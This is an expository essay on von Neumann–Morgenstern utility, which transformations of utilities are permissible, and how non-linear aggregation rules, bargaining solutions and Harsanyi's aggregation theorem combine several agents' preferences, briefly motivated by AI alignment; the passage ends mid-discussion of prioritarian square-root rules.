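# Non-linear utility functions and the aggregation of preferences across agents

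## What a utility function says, and three ways it can be non-linear

A utility function represents one agent's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose under risk. Moral philosophers and voting theorists also use them to combine several agents' preferences into one ranking or choice. A procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule. The simplest rule adds up everyone's numbers for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

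The numbers in a utility function are partly a matter of convention. If a group chooses by adding its members' utilities, rescaling one member's numbers may change which option it picks, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The shape of the function matters too, but discussions of it can be confusing because writers use "non-linear" to describe a feature of an agent, a step in an analyst's calculation, or a way of combining agents' utilities.

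Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, met this problem in practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges what it describes as the field's dominant practice, which treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for values and aims AI systems at the preferences of one or more humans. An AI that serves more than one person needs a rule for combining their preferences, and so do agents who propose to merge their goals and pursue the result jointly.

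### From preferences to numbers

Suppose Ann prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. (The cities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).) Any numbers that put Cardiff highest and Amsterdam lowest represent her ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000. Theorists call such numbers ordinal, and they are no use for evaluating gambles. A coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, so it looks better than a flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second flip now looks better. The comparison therefore depends on the choice of numbers rather than on anything about the agent.

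Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by asking about gambles. Imagine that Ann can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives her Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and Bangkok if p is close to 0. At some value in between, say p = 3/4, she is indifferent. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok must be 3/4, because the lottery she finds equally good is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. Had she been indifferent at p = 1/10, the utility of Bangkok would be 0.1, hardly better than Amsterdam. With more outcomes, we repeat the question for each outcome between the best and the worst.

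The result is a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function, which means that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Not every agent has such a function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives four conditions on preferences that are jointly necessary and sufficient:

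- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any worst, middle and best option, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. (This guarantees that the question put to Ann has an answer.)
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

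Rational decision-making is then "best-average-case decision making", as Demski puts it in an Alignment Forum wiki entry. The theorem requires only that the agent's preferences have the right pattern, not that the agent calculate anything.

People sometimes violate these axioms. Continuity implies that some small enough chance of death is worth accepting for $10. Many people deny this, though they would presumably cross a road, at a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. The evidence against independence is stronger. In the 1950s, Maurice Allais found that people choose inconsistently between lotteries of roughly this form. One option pays $2,400 on each of 100 tickets. The other pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the sure $2,400. But when the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, many of the same people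 prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. Independence forbids this switch because only a part common to both options changed, so no vNM utility function fits these preferences. People have long disputed whether such preferences are irrational or the axiom is too strong. Strictly, the results about combining vNM utilities apply only to agents who satisfy the axioms.

### The arbitrary zero, and a puzzle about ice cream

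Ann's preferences don't determine the values 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff. If we had assigned them 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would have to be 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is 4 times the old one, plus 1. Replacing u by au + b, with a greater than zero, is called a positive affine transformation. It changes only the unit and the zero of the scale. By the uniqueness part of the theorem, no other change keeps expected values in line with the agent's choices.

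Liron (2016), in *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, described a case where this harmless change seems to reverse a preference. Vanilla has utility 3 and chocolate 8. A 50% chance of chocolate is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, which beats certain vanilla at 3. Adding 4 to both utilities makes vanilla 7 and chocolate 12. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is less than certain vanilla at 7.

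The replies pointed out that the calculations had overlooked a third outcome, getting no ice cream. The first calculation implicitly gave it a utility of 0, and the second left it at 0 while adding 4 to the other utilities. If it is also raised by 4, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 and the vanilla is worth 7, so the gamble wins by 1, as it did before. One commenter recommended using ratios of differences instead of the raw numbers. The difference in utility between nothing and chocolate is 8/3 times the difference between nothing and vanilla, both on the old scale, where it is (8 − 0)/(3 − 0), and on the new one, where it is (12 − 4)/(7 − 4). These ratios contain all the information in the utilities about the agent.

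These utilities don't measure how one agent compares with another. Suppose Ben ranks the three cities exactly as Ann does and is also indifferent at 3/4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Cardiff could still be a dream come true for one of them and the best of a bad lot for the other. Adding Ann's utility to Ben's therefore requires a further decision about units, which their preferences don't settle.

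### Linear in probability, curved in money

vNM utility is always linear in probability. Moving ten percentage points of chance from Amsterdam to Cardiff adds 0.1 to a lottery's value for Ann, whether her chance of Cardiff rises from 0 to 10% or from 90% to 100%. This comes with the method of measurement, since the scale is made of probabilities.

A utility function need not be linear in money or any other resource. Without risk, its curvature would not matter, because the functions c, √c, c² and ln c, where c is an amount of money, all represent the same preference for more money over less, as Princeton University's lecture notes *Risk Aversion* (2009) explain. But they represent different preferences over gambles when people maximise expected utility. A coin flip between £0 and £100 gives someone with utility √c an expected utility of 5, the average of 0 and 10. A sure £25 gives the same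 utility, so £25 is this person's certainty equivalent, the sure sum they find exactly as good as the gamble. The certainty equivalent is £50 for someone with utility c and about £71 for someone with utility c².

A function that bends downward, like √c, is concave, and one that bends upward, like c², is convex. An agent is risk averse if and only if its utility function is concave, risk neutral if and only if it is linear, and risk seeking if and only if it is convex. The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare derive this from Jensen's inequality, by which the average height of two points on a downward-bending curve is lower than the height of the curve midway between them. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli applied the idea to a puzzle from his cousin Nicolaus, in which a game pays 2ⁿ ducats if a coin first lands heads on the nth toss. The expected payout is infinite, yet nobody would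 pay much to play. With logarithmic utility, and ignoring the player's existing wealth, the game is worth 4 ducats.

Curvature also has a standard measure, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −u″/u′, which is the rate at which the function's slope falls, divided by the slope. The premium an agent would pay to avoid a small risk is roughly half the variance of the risk times this coefficient. For √c the coefficient is 1/(2c), so a richer agent would pay less to avoid a risk of the same size. Multiplying u by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the coefficient, which is good evidence that it measures something about the agent rather than the choice of units.

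Forum writers often define utility directly over resources, as the value of the best outcome an agent could reach with a given quantity. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024) does this, and sorts agents into concave, linear and convex according to whether each extra unit adds less vNM utility than the last, the same amount, or more. A convex agent whose utility doubles with every unit would stake everything it has on a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining ten more units. The post describes concave agents roughly as wanting further units less, but doubts that this means much without reference to expected values. That doubt seems right for vNM utility, because the evidence for the shape of the curve is how the agent chooses between gambles.

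### Three things called non-linear

The most familiar kind of non-linearity is curvature in resources. If Ann's vNM utility for money is √c, that is a fact about her preferences, which we learn by watching which gambles she accepts. An analyst who "corrects" it to c is no longer describing Ann's preferences.

A non-linear rescaling is a change that the analyst makes to the utilities. Squaring Ann's utilities for the cities, 0, 3/4 and 1, gives 0, 9/16 and 1, which keeps the cities in the right order. But a lottery with a 65% chance of Cardiff now scores 0.65 against Bangkok's 0.5625, and so appears to beat it, although Ann prefers Bangkok to any such lottery with less than a 75% chance of Cardiff. If the analyst instead computes the expected utility of each lottery first and then squares the totals, the ranking doesn't change, because the higher total stays higher. The Princeton University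 notes make the same point with logarithms. The exponential of p₁ ln c₁ + p₂ ln c₂ ranks gambles exactly as the original expression does, though it is no longer an expectation.

You can't tell from the formula alone which of these is going on. The function √c correctly describes Ann, but for Ben, who is risk neutral and has utility c, it is a non-linear rescaling that mispredicts his choices.

A non-linear aggregation rule leaves each agent's utility function unchanged but combines the functions non-linearly. Suppose two colleagues have utilities on agreed scales. One plan gives them 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. Adding the utilities favours the first plan, 10 to 9, while multiplying them favours the more equal second plan, 20 to 9. Economists call such rules *nonlinear social welfare functions*, which is also the title of Harsanyi (1975).

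Some rules closely resemble rescaling. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, describes prioritarians as ranking outcomes by the sum of a concave transform of each person's well-being. If well-being is vNM utility and the transform is the square root, the balanced plan wins again, 4.24 to 4. Whether the prioritarian has misdescribed the colleagues depends on what is being claimed. Greaves distinguishes a function that merely represents a ranking of gambles, by giving better gambles higher numbers, from one that "expectationally represents" it, so that expected values over outcomes reproduce the ranking. Someone who offers √u as a colleague's own vNM utility is claiming that it expectationally represents the colleague's ranking, and is mistaken. Someone who accepts u as the colleague's utility, but holds that the group should add up square roots,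 is making a proposal about groups and does not misreport anyone's preferences. The proposal may still be a bad one, and the main reason to think so is John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which leads to weighted sums.

### Marginal weight

Comparing how these operations affect each agent requires a measure of how much that agent counts. We use the agent's marginal weight, which is how much the group's score rises per unit increase in that agent's vNM utility, measured in a fixed representation.

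Ann and a new companion, Carl, choose one city together by adding their utilities. Carl ranks the cities in the reverse of Ann's order, and his utility for Bangkok is halfway between those for his best and worst cities. The right-hand columns show the effect of rewriting Ann's utilities as 4u + 1.

| City | Ann | Carl | Sum | Ann, rewritten | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
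| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The choice moves from Bangkok, a compromise, to Cardiff, Ann's favourite. Ann's preferences are the same in both versions, but her marginal weight, measured on her original scale, has risen from 1 to 4 while Carl's has stayed at 1. The added constant had no effect on the choice because it raised every city by one point. With Carl's weight at 1, Bangkok wins if Ann's weight is between 2/3 and 2, Cardiff wins if it is higher, and Amsterdam wins if it is lower. The definition requires a fixed representation because otherwise each sum could be measured against its own version of Ann's utility. Her weight would then be 1 both times, which would hide the change that altered the outcome.

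A section heading in the forum post *VNM expected utility theory* reads "Sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare". Ann's weight of 4, for example, gives her extra influence over the trip, but it isn't evidence that she would enjoy Cardiff four times as much.

In a weighted sum of utilities, the marginal weights are constant. If the sum instead uses the square root of Ann's utility u, her marginal weight is 1/(2√u), which is 1 when u is 0.25 and 0.5 when u is 1, so she counts for more when she is worse off. If the group multiplies two people's utilities, each person's marginal weight is the other person's utility. In the plan that gives the colleagues 9 and 1, the one with 1 has a weight of 9 and the other has a weight of 1. If Ann's utility for money is √c and the group simply adds utilities, her marginal weight is 1 however rich she is, but an extra pound adds about 0.1 to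 the total when she has £25 and about 0.05 when she has £100.

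## Which changes to a utility function are acceptable

When Ann and Carl added their utilities, rewriting hers as 4u + 1 changed their destination from Bangkok to Cardiff. It would not have changed Ann's choice if she had been travelling alone. Whether a change is acceptable therefore depends on how the utilities are used. The simplest use is to predict one agent's choices between gambles, and for that only positive affine transformations are acceptable.

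### One agent

Denti (2015) sets out the proof in a page of lecture notes, *Expected Utility*. Suppose that the expected values of two utility functions, U and V, both rank gambles as an agent does. Let x and y be two outcomes such that the agent prefers x to y. (If there is no such pair, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, and U and V are both constant.) We want to show that V's values at x and y determine its value at every other outcome z.

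Start with a z that the agent ranks between x and y. U(z) then lies some fraction λ of the way up from U(y) to U(x):

λ = (U(z) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)).

A lottery that gives x with probability λ, and y otherwise, has an expected U equal to U(z), so the agent is indifferent between this lottery and z. The expected values of V must agree:

V(z) = λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(y).

Substituting for λ gives V(z) = αU(z) + β, where α = (V(x) − V(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)) and β = V(y) − αU(y). Neither α nor β depends on z, and α is positive because U and V are both higher at x than at y. If z is better than x, we write x as a lottery between z and y and solve for V(z), which gives the same α and β. We also get the same α and β if z is worse than y.

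A change to a utility function can keep the outcomes in order and the larger gaps between them larger, but still alter which gambles the agent appears to prefer. The handbook chapter *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives the example of changing utilities of 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 2 and 5. Every comparison between gaps stays the same, but the middle outcome moves from a third of the way up the scale to a quarter. An agent who was indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, now appears to prefer the gamble.

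Denti rules out another kind of change. Suppose an analyst wants to treat Bangkok and Cardiff as tied for Ann without reversing any of her preferences between gambles. The only vNM utility function that does this treats all three cities as tied. Raising Bangkok from 0.75 to 1, for example, ranks it above an 80% chance of Cardiff, which Ann prefers to Bangkok. Capping or rounding someone's utilities can therefore reverse some of their preferences between gambles.

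### Before or after the expectation

An agent whose utilities for three outcomes are 0, 0.6 and 1 prefers the middle outcome for certain to a fair coin flip between the other two, which has an expected utility of 0.5. Squaring the utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which reverses this preference because 0.36 is less than 0.5. The agent prefers the middle outcome to any lottery between the extremes with less than a 60% chance of the best one. Squaring lowers this threshold to 36%, so it reverses the agent's preference whenever the chance is between 36% and 60%. Taking square roots causes the opposite error by raising the threshold to about 77%. A convex transformation represents someone more willing to take risks than the agent, and a concave one represents someone more cautious.

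Squaring after taking the expectation doesn't change the ranking, just as it didn't with Ann's cities. The middle outcome scores 0.36 and the coin flip 0.25, so the middle outcome still ranks higher. In general, if φ is an increasing function and E is the expected value, φ(E[u]) always ranks gambles the same way as E[u]. By the uniqueness proof, E[φ(u)] does so only if φ is affine on the utilities in question.

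φ(E[u]) no longer has the expected-value form, since the coin's score of 0.25 is not the average of its outcomes' scores, 0 and 1. d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that every utility representation of vNM preferences either has this form or is an increasing transformation of one that does. Amartya Sen's and John Weymark's critique of Harsanyi starts from the existence of these other representations. φ(E[u]) still reflects the agent's attitude to risk, but computing the Arrow–Pratt coefficient requires undoing φ first. For a single agent, the choice between E[u] and its square is only a matter of convention, but in a group it matters because adding Ann's squared score to Carl's utility gives a different total from adding her original one.

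### Changing everyone's utilities, or only one person's

Multiplying Ann's utilities by 4 changed the pair's choice to Cardiff, but if we multiply Carl's by 4 as well, Bangkok again has the highest total, 5 against 4 for each of the other cities. So a transformation for a group is a list of functions, one for each agent, and a theorist has to say which lists are permissible.

In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain that social choice theorists count two sets of utility functions as informationally equivalent if a permissible transformation turns one into the other. They require an aggregation rule to rank the options identically in both. A statement about the agents is meaningful if it is true in all equivalent sets or false in all of them. For example, "Ann gains more than Carl loses if they switch from Amsterdam to Bangkok" is true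 on the original numbers, since Ann gains 0.75 and Carl loses 0.5. Multiplying both agents' utilities by the same positive number keeps it true, but doubling only Carl's makes it false. So the statement is meaningful if the two must share a unit, but not if each can have their own.

The fewer transformations a theorist permits, the more information the numbers must contain. The uniqueness proof doesn't settle how many to permit, because it shows only that Ann's choices between gambles don't fix the zero and unit of her utility scale. Something else might fix them, such as evidence about her feelings or an agreement with Carl. Refusing to compare people's utilities is as much a modelling assumption as comparing them. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that we can choose between these assumptions directly by moral intuition, and propose judging each one by the aggregation rules it allows. This seems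 the right approach, since most people have a view about dictatorship but few have one about "invariance to separate affine transformations".

### What survives under each assumption

The results in the table all assume that there are at least three options and that the rule must rank them whatever the agents' utilities are. They also assume the Pareto principle, which requires the group to prefer one option to another if everyone does, and binary independence of irrelevant alternatives, which allows the group's ranking of two options to depend only on the agents' utilities for those two. This second condition is different from the independence axiom for gambles. Most of the results also assume continuity, which means that tiny changes in utilities never cause jumps in the ranking.

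Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem covers the ordinal case, and Sen extended it to cardinal utilities in 1970, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) recount in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. The results for comparable units and comparable levels come from d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, and the result for ratio scales comes from Weymark and Tsui (1997), *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*.

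| Assumption | Permissible changes | What remains comparable | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | A different increasing function for each agent | Each agent's own ranking | Dictatorship |
| Cardinal without comparison | A different unit and zero for each agent | Each agent's own gains and losses | Dictatorship |
| Comparable units | One unit for all, a different zero for each | Gains and losses across agents | Weighted sums; the plain sum if names don't matter |
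| Comparable levels | One increasing function for all | Who is better off than whom | If names don't matter, rules that follow one position, such as the worst-off; also leximin |
| Separate ratio scales | A different unit for each agent, zeros fixed | Each agent's percentage gains, and who is above or below zero | Weighted products if utilities are positive; dictatorship if they can have any sign |

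Under dictatorship the group's ranking follows one agent's preferences, whatever the others want.

Sen's result is surprising because a cardinal scale contains far more information than a ranking. Blackorby and Bossert's proof explains why the extra information doesn't help. Binary independence makes the rule compare options two at a time, so each comparison uses only two numbers from each agent. A straight line passes through any two points, so an affine function can match any increasing function on those two numbers, however curved it is. For example, Ann's utilities for Bangkok and Cardiff are 0.75 and 1. An increasing function might turn them into 0 and 100, but so does the affine transformation 400u − 300. Separate affine changes can therefore do everything to a single pair of options that separate increasing functions can, and the cardinal case reduces to the ordinal one. The gap of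 0.25 can be identified as a quarter of Ann's range only by including a third option, Amsterdam.

Some familiar procedures avoid dictatorship by using such a third point to compare two options. If a group rescales each agent's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then adds them up, a new option may change the ranking of two old ones, which violates binary independence. Nash's bargaining solution uses the disagreement point, from which it measures each agent's gains.

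When utilities have comparable units, the case for the plain sum rests on an argument that d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty. It needs the Pareto principle and anonymity, which means that swapping who gets which utility doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose one plan gives two colleagues 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 6, so both total 10. By anonymity, we can list each plan from lowest to highest, as (1, 9) and (4, 6). Because each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 1 from the first place in both lists and 6 from the second, which leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). These are identical when sorted, and none of the steps can change the ranking, so the original plans must tie. The same procedure works for any two plans with equal totals. If one plan has a higher total, we can subtract the surplus from it in equal parts per person, and the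 reduced plan then ties with the other. Everyone prefers the original plan to the reduced one, so by the Pareto principle the plan with the higher total wins.

Without a common unit, rescaling one agent's utilities can change the ranking that a weighted sum produces. Suppose Ann prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, Carl prefers Amsterdam, and a weighted sum that gives both of them positive weight ranks Cardiff higher. Multiplying Carl's utilities by a large enough number reverses the ranking. If that multiplication is acceptable, it must leave the ranking unchanged, so the only weighted sums left are those that give all the weight to one agent. D'Aspremont and Gevers derive Arrow's and Sen's conclusions this way in their handbook chapter.

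The comparable-units assumption is also closely connected with risk. D'Aspremont and Mongin prove that a group ranking of utility lists satisfies the independence axiom if and only if it is unaffected by a common change of unit and separate changes of zero. Such invariance implies independence because mixing two options with a third, in proportions λ and 1 − λ, multiplies each agent's utilities for both options by λ and then adds a constant, equal to 1 − λ times that agent's utility for the third option. Conversely, anyone who wants the group to obey independence over gambles is committed to comparable units, even if they didn't mean to compare people.

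When utility levels are comparable across people, a non-linear rescaling is harmless to the group provided that everyone's utility is rescaled in the same way. Suppose one plan gives two colleagues utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. A rule based on the worse-off colleague's utility ranks the second plan higher, 4 to 1, and still does after every utility is replaced by its square root, 2 to 1. Adding the utilities instead favours the first plan before the change and the second after it. Leximin refines the worst-off rule by comparing the next-worst-off person if there is a tie. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider rules that satisfy anonymity, give no influence to people who are indifferent between all the options, and meet a strong Pareto principle, under which a gain for one person at no one's expense is an improvement. They show that whenever two people disagree and one is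 worse off than the other under both options, such a rule must either always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. The size of the gain makes no difference, because only the order of the levels is meaningful.

Rules that add up a curved function of utility, such as prioritarian rules, need still more information. Blackorby and Bossert report that rankings based on the sum of a power of utility, such as the square root, stay the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same number, but can change if we add the same number to everyone's. Adding 100 to all the utilities in the last example makes the sums of square roots 20.49 for the first plan and 20.44 for the second, so the unequal plan now ranks higher. A prioritarian who uses square roots therefore needs a utility scale with a meaningful zero. According to Nebel (2024), the strongest scale on which welfare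 could plausibly be measured has a shared unit and a meaningful zero.

### Why separate scaling leads to a product

Suppose each agent's utility u is positive, with a fixed zero but an arbitrary unit, and let v = ln u. Multiplying an agent's u by a positive constant a adds ln a to that agent's v. A rule is therefore unaffected by separate scalings of the agents' u exactly when it is unaffected by separate shifts of their v.

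Such a rule must rank options by a weighted sum of the v's. To see why, suppose the rule ranks two points P and Q equally on a graph whose axes are two agents' values of v, and let M be their midpoint. If the rule ranked M above P, shifting both M and P by the step from P to M would give Q and M, so the rule would have to rank Q above M. Q would then rank above P, which contradicts the tie. For the same reason, M can't rank below P. By taking midpoints of midpoints, repeating the steps outwards and using continuity to fill the gaps, we find that every point on the straight line through P and Q ties with them. Shifting this line produces parallel lines of ties, which are the contours of a weighted sum. The handbook chapter by d'Aspremont and Gevers has the proof for any number of agents.

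With weights w₁ and w₂, the sum w₁ ln u₁ + w₂ ln u₂ is the logarithm of u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂. Because the logarithm is increasing, the sum ranks options the same way as this weighted product. Anonymity makes the exponents equal, so the ranking is the same as that given by the plain product u₁ × u₂. Without anonymity, scaling invariance does not restrict the exponents, and bargaining theorists interpret unequal ones as unequal bargaining power.

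For Ann and Carl, the products are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.375 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 4 raises Bangkok's product to 1.5, and it still wins. But adding 10 to Ann's utilities gives Amsterdam 10, Bangkok about 5.4 and Cardiff 0, so the pair go to the city Ann likes least. The added constant makes the percentage differences between Ann's utilities tiny and leaves Carl's unchanged. When utilities are multiplied together, then, adding a constant to one person's utilities changes how much influence each person has, and rescaling them is harmless, which is the reverse of what happens with sums.

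The restriction to positive utilities is essential. Weymark and Tsui show that if utilities can be zero, no continuous rule that is unaffected by scaling each agent's utility separately satisfies the strong Pareto principle. The product, for example, violates it by scoring utilities of 0 and 1 the same as 0 and 2. If utilities can also be negative, the only such rules that satisfy even the weaker Pareto principle are dictatorships. When one agent's utility is positive and the other's is negative, the logarithmic argument gives contours that all approach the point where both utilities are zero, unless one agent's exponent is zero. By continuity, every contour that approaches this point would tie with it, and therefore with every other contour, which violates the Pareto principle.

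### Bargaining with rankings alone

Bargaining theory starts with more structure than Arrow's theorem does, since it has a disagreement point and a set of feasible agreements. With two bargainers, this extra structure does not make up for utilities that are merely ordinal. A bargaining solution is ordinal if it keeps picking the same agreement when each bargainer's utilities undergo a different increasing transformation. In the late 1960s, Lloyd Shapley proved that no ordinal two-person solution is both efficient, meaning that it picks a point on the Pareto frontier, and non-discriminatory. Safra and Samet sketch the proof in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* (2004).

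For example, let the disagreement point be (0, 0) and let the frontier be all pairs of nonnegative utilities x and y that add up to 1. Replace x by x² and y by 1 − (1 − y)². Both functions are increasing, and both leave 0 and 1 unchanged. A frontier point (x, 1 − x) moves to (x², 1 − x²), which is also on the frontier. The new bargaining problem is therefore the same as the original, so its solution must be the same pair of numbers. But the solution must also move with the transformation, so it has to be a point that the transformation leaves unchanged. This rules out the equal split (½, ½), which moves to (¼, ¾). On the frontier, x = x² only at 0 and 1, so one bargainer gets everything and the other gets no more than they would without a deal. Off the frontier, the transformation also fixes (0, 0), which is no agreement, and (1, 1), which is infeasible.

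Kıbrıs (2012) states the result without mentioning efficiency: in two-person bargaining, every rule that always leaves both parties strictly better off than disagreement violates ordinal invariance. The argument doesn't apply to affine transformations, because the only one that leaves both 0 and 1 in place changes nothing. This is why a solution for cardinal utilities, such as Nash's, is possible. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, thought this realistic, since people who bargain have to decide how much they want something as well as what they want. The summary of the paper's 1988 printing notes that the argument doesn't require gambles, so the measure of intensity need not come from attitudes to risk.

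The impossibility holds only for two people. Shapley found an ordinal solution for three that is efficient and treats them alike, and Safra and Samet extended it to larger groups. Shapley's procedure starts at the disagreement point a and finds the point x such that replacing any one person's utility in x with their utility in a gives a point on the frontier. It then repeats this step from each new point. If three people's utilities must add up to 1 and disagreement gives them 0 each, the steps give each person ½, then ¼, then ⅜, converging to ⅓. The procedure depends only on which points are on the frontier, and increasing transformations preserve that. With two people, the same steps give each person 1, then 0, then 1 again, and never converge.

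Kıbrıs notes that no ordinal rule, for any number of people, satisfies all of Nash's other axioms. Shapley's three-person solution satisfies efficiency and equal treatment, so it must violate the axiom that removing agreements nobody chose should not change the outcome.

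## What breaks when utilities are transformed non-linearly before they are added

Prioritarians add up a curved function of each person's utility, such as its square root, to favour the worse-off. If the numbers are vNM utilities and the group faces risk, taking square roots before computing expected values will sometimes lead the group to turn down a gamble that every member prefers, while taking them afterwards violates the independence axiom. Other curved functions also lead to one of these two problems, because of a theorem that John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

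### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Suppose that every member of a group has preferences over gambles that satisfy the vNM axioms, and that the group's own preferences satisfy them too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Economists call this last condition Pareto indifference. Choose any vNM utility functions v₁, …, vₙ for the members and v for the group. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every gamble,

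v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b.

So the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' vNM utilities. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. If the group also prefers any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, add that the weights are unique if and only if no member's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. In an example adapted from theirs, a third member's utility always equals the sum of the first two members'. Then 2v₁ + 2v₂ is the same function as v₁ + v₂ + v₃ and as 3v₁ + 3v₂ − v₃, so the third member's weight could be 0, 1 or −1.

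With finitely many outcomes, the proof needs only one fact from linear algebra. Mennen sketches it in the comments on the LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. We can write each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome, and each gamble as a list of probabilities. Subtracting the second of two gambles from the first gives a list z whose entries add up to 0. Multiplying a person's utilities by the matching entries of z and adding the results gives the amount by which that person prefers the first gamble. Conversely, any list z that adds up to 0 and isn't all zeros is a positive multiple of the difference between two gambles. The first has probabilities proportional to the positive entries, and the second has probabilities proportional to the absolute values of the negative entries.

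Suppose that v is not a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. By linear algebra, there is then a list z whose entries add up to 0 and whose dot product with each member's utilities is 0, but whose dot product with v is not 0. Because its entries add up to 0, z is proportional to the difference between the probabilities of two gambles. Every member is indifferent between these gambles but the group is not, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

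Unanimity over gambles only covers strict preferences, but Mennen shows that it also implies that the group is indifferent whenever every member is, provided that there are two options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. Suppose that every member is indifferent between A and B, but the group prefers B. If we mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, every member prefers the mixture containing A. But if the chance is small enough, the group still prefers the mixture containing B, which violates unanimity.

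The algebra doesn't make it obvious why the answer is a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a more intuitive argument. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In one gamble, a coin decides whether they both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Both gambles give each person a 50% chance of the fruit they like, so the group must be indifferent between them. If W is the group's utility, with Ann's fruit listed first, then

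W(apple, strawberry) + W(coconut, coconut) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

Rearranging this shows that swapping Ann's coconut for an apple adds the same amount to W whether Bob has a strawberry or a coconut. Someone who cares about equality would usually want the swap to add more when Bob has the strawberry, since Ann would otherwise be worse off than Bob, but the two premises together rule this out.

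### The weights stay open

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Ann and Carl can satisfy its premises with any positive weights, so it doesn't settle which city they should visit. If we rewrite Ann's utilities as 4u + 1 and keep the group's preferences the same, her weight falls to a quarter of its previous value and b changes to offset the added constant. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark (1991) therefore calls the rules that Harsanyi derived "weighted utilitarian".

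Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof shows what a weight means. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 0 for their worst fruit and 1 for their best, and the group has a utility of 0 when both get their worst and 1 when both get their best. Ann's weight is then the group's utility when she gets her best fruit and Bob gets his worst. Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine that number, so someone has to judge what it should be. If we can compare well-being between people, we might also require anonymity, so that it doesn't matter who has which level. Everyone's utility must then be the same function of their well-being, up to a constant, and everyone gets the same weight. Otherwise the group needs a way to normalise utilities.

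Harsanyi compared the weights to subjective probabilities. A rational person who lacks the evidence to assign objective probabilities must still act as if they had assigned probabilities, and a group that satisfies the premises must likewise act as if it had compared its members' utilities.

### Square roots of outcome utilities

Two colleagues have utilities on agreed scales. A safe plan gives them 0.4 each. A risky plan gives them either 1 each or 0 each, depending on a coin flip. Both prefer the risky plan because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the group scores each outcome by adding the square roots of their utilities, and chooses the plan with the higher expected score. The risky plan scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, and the safe plan scores √0.4 + √0.4, or about 1.26. The group therefore chooses the safe plan, even though both colleagues prefer the risky one.

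Equality can't justify this choice, because the colleagues always do equally well. The square root is meant to help whoever is worse off, but here it only makes the group more cautious than its members. The group overrules them whenever the safe plan gives each of them a utility between 0.25 and 0.5.

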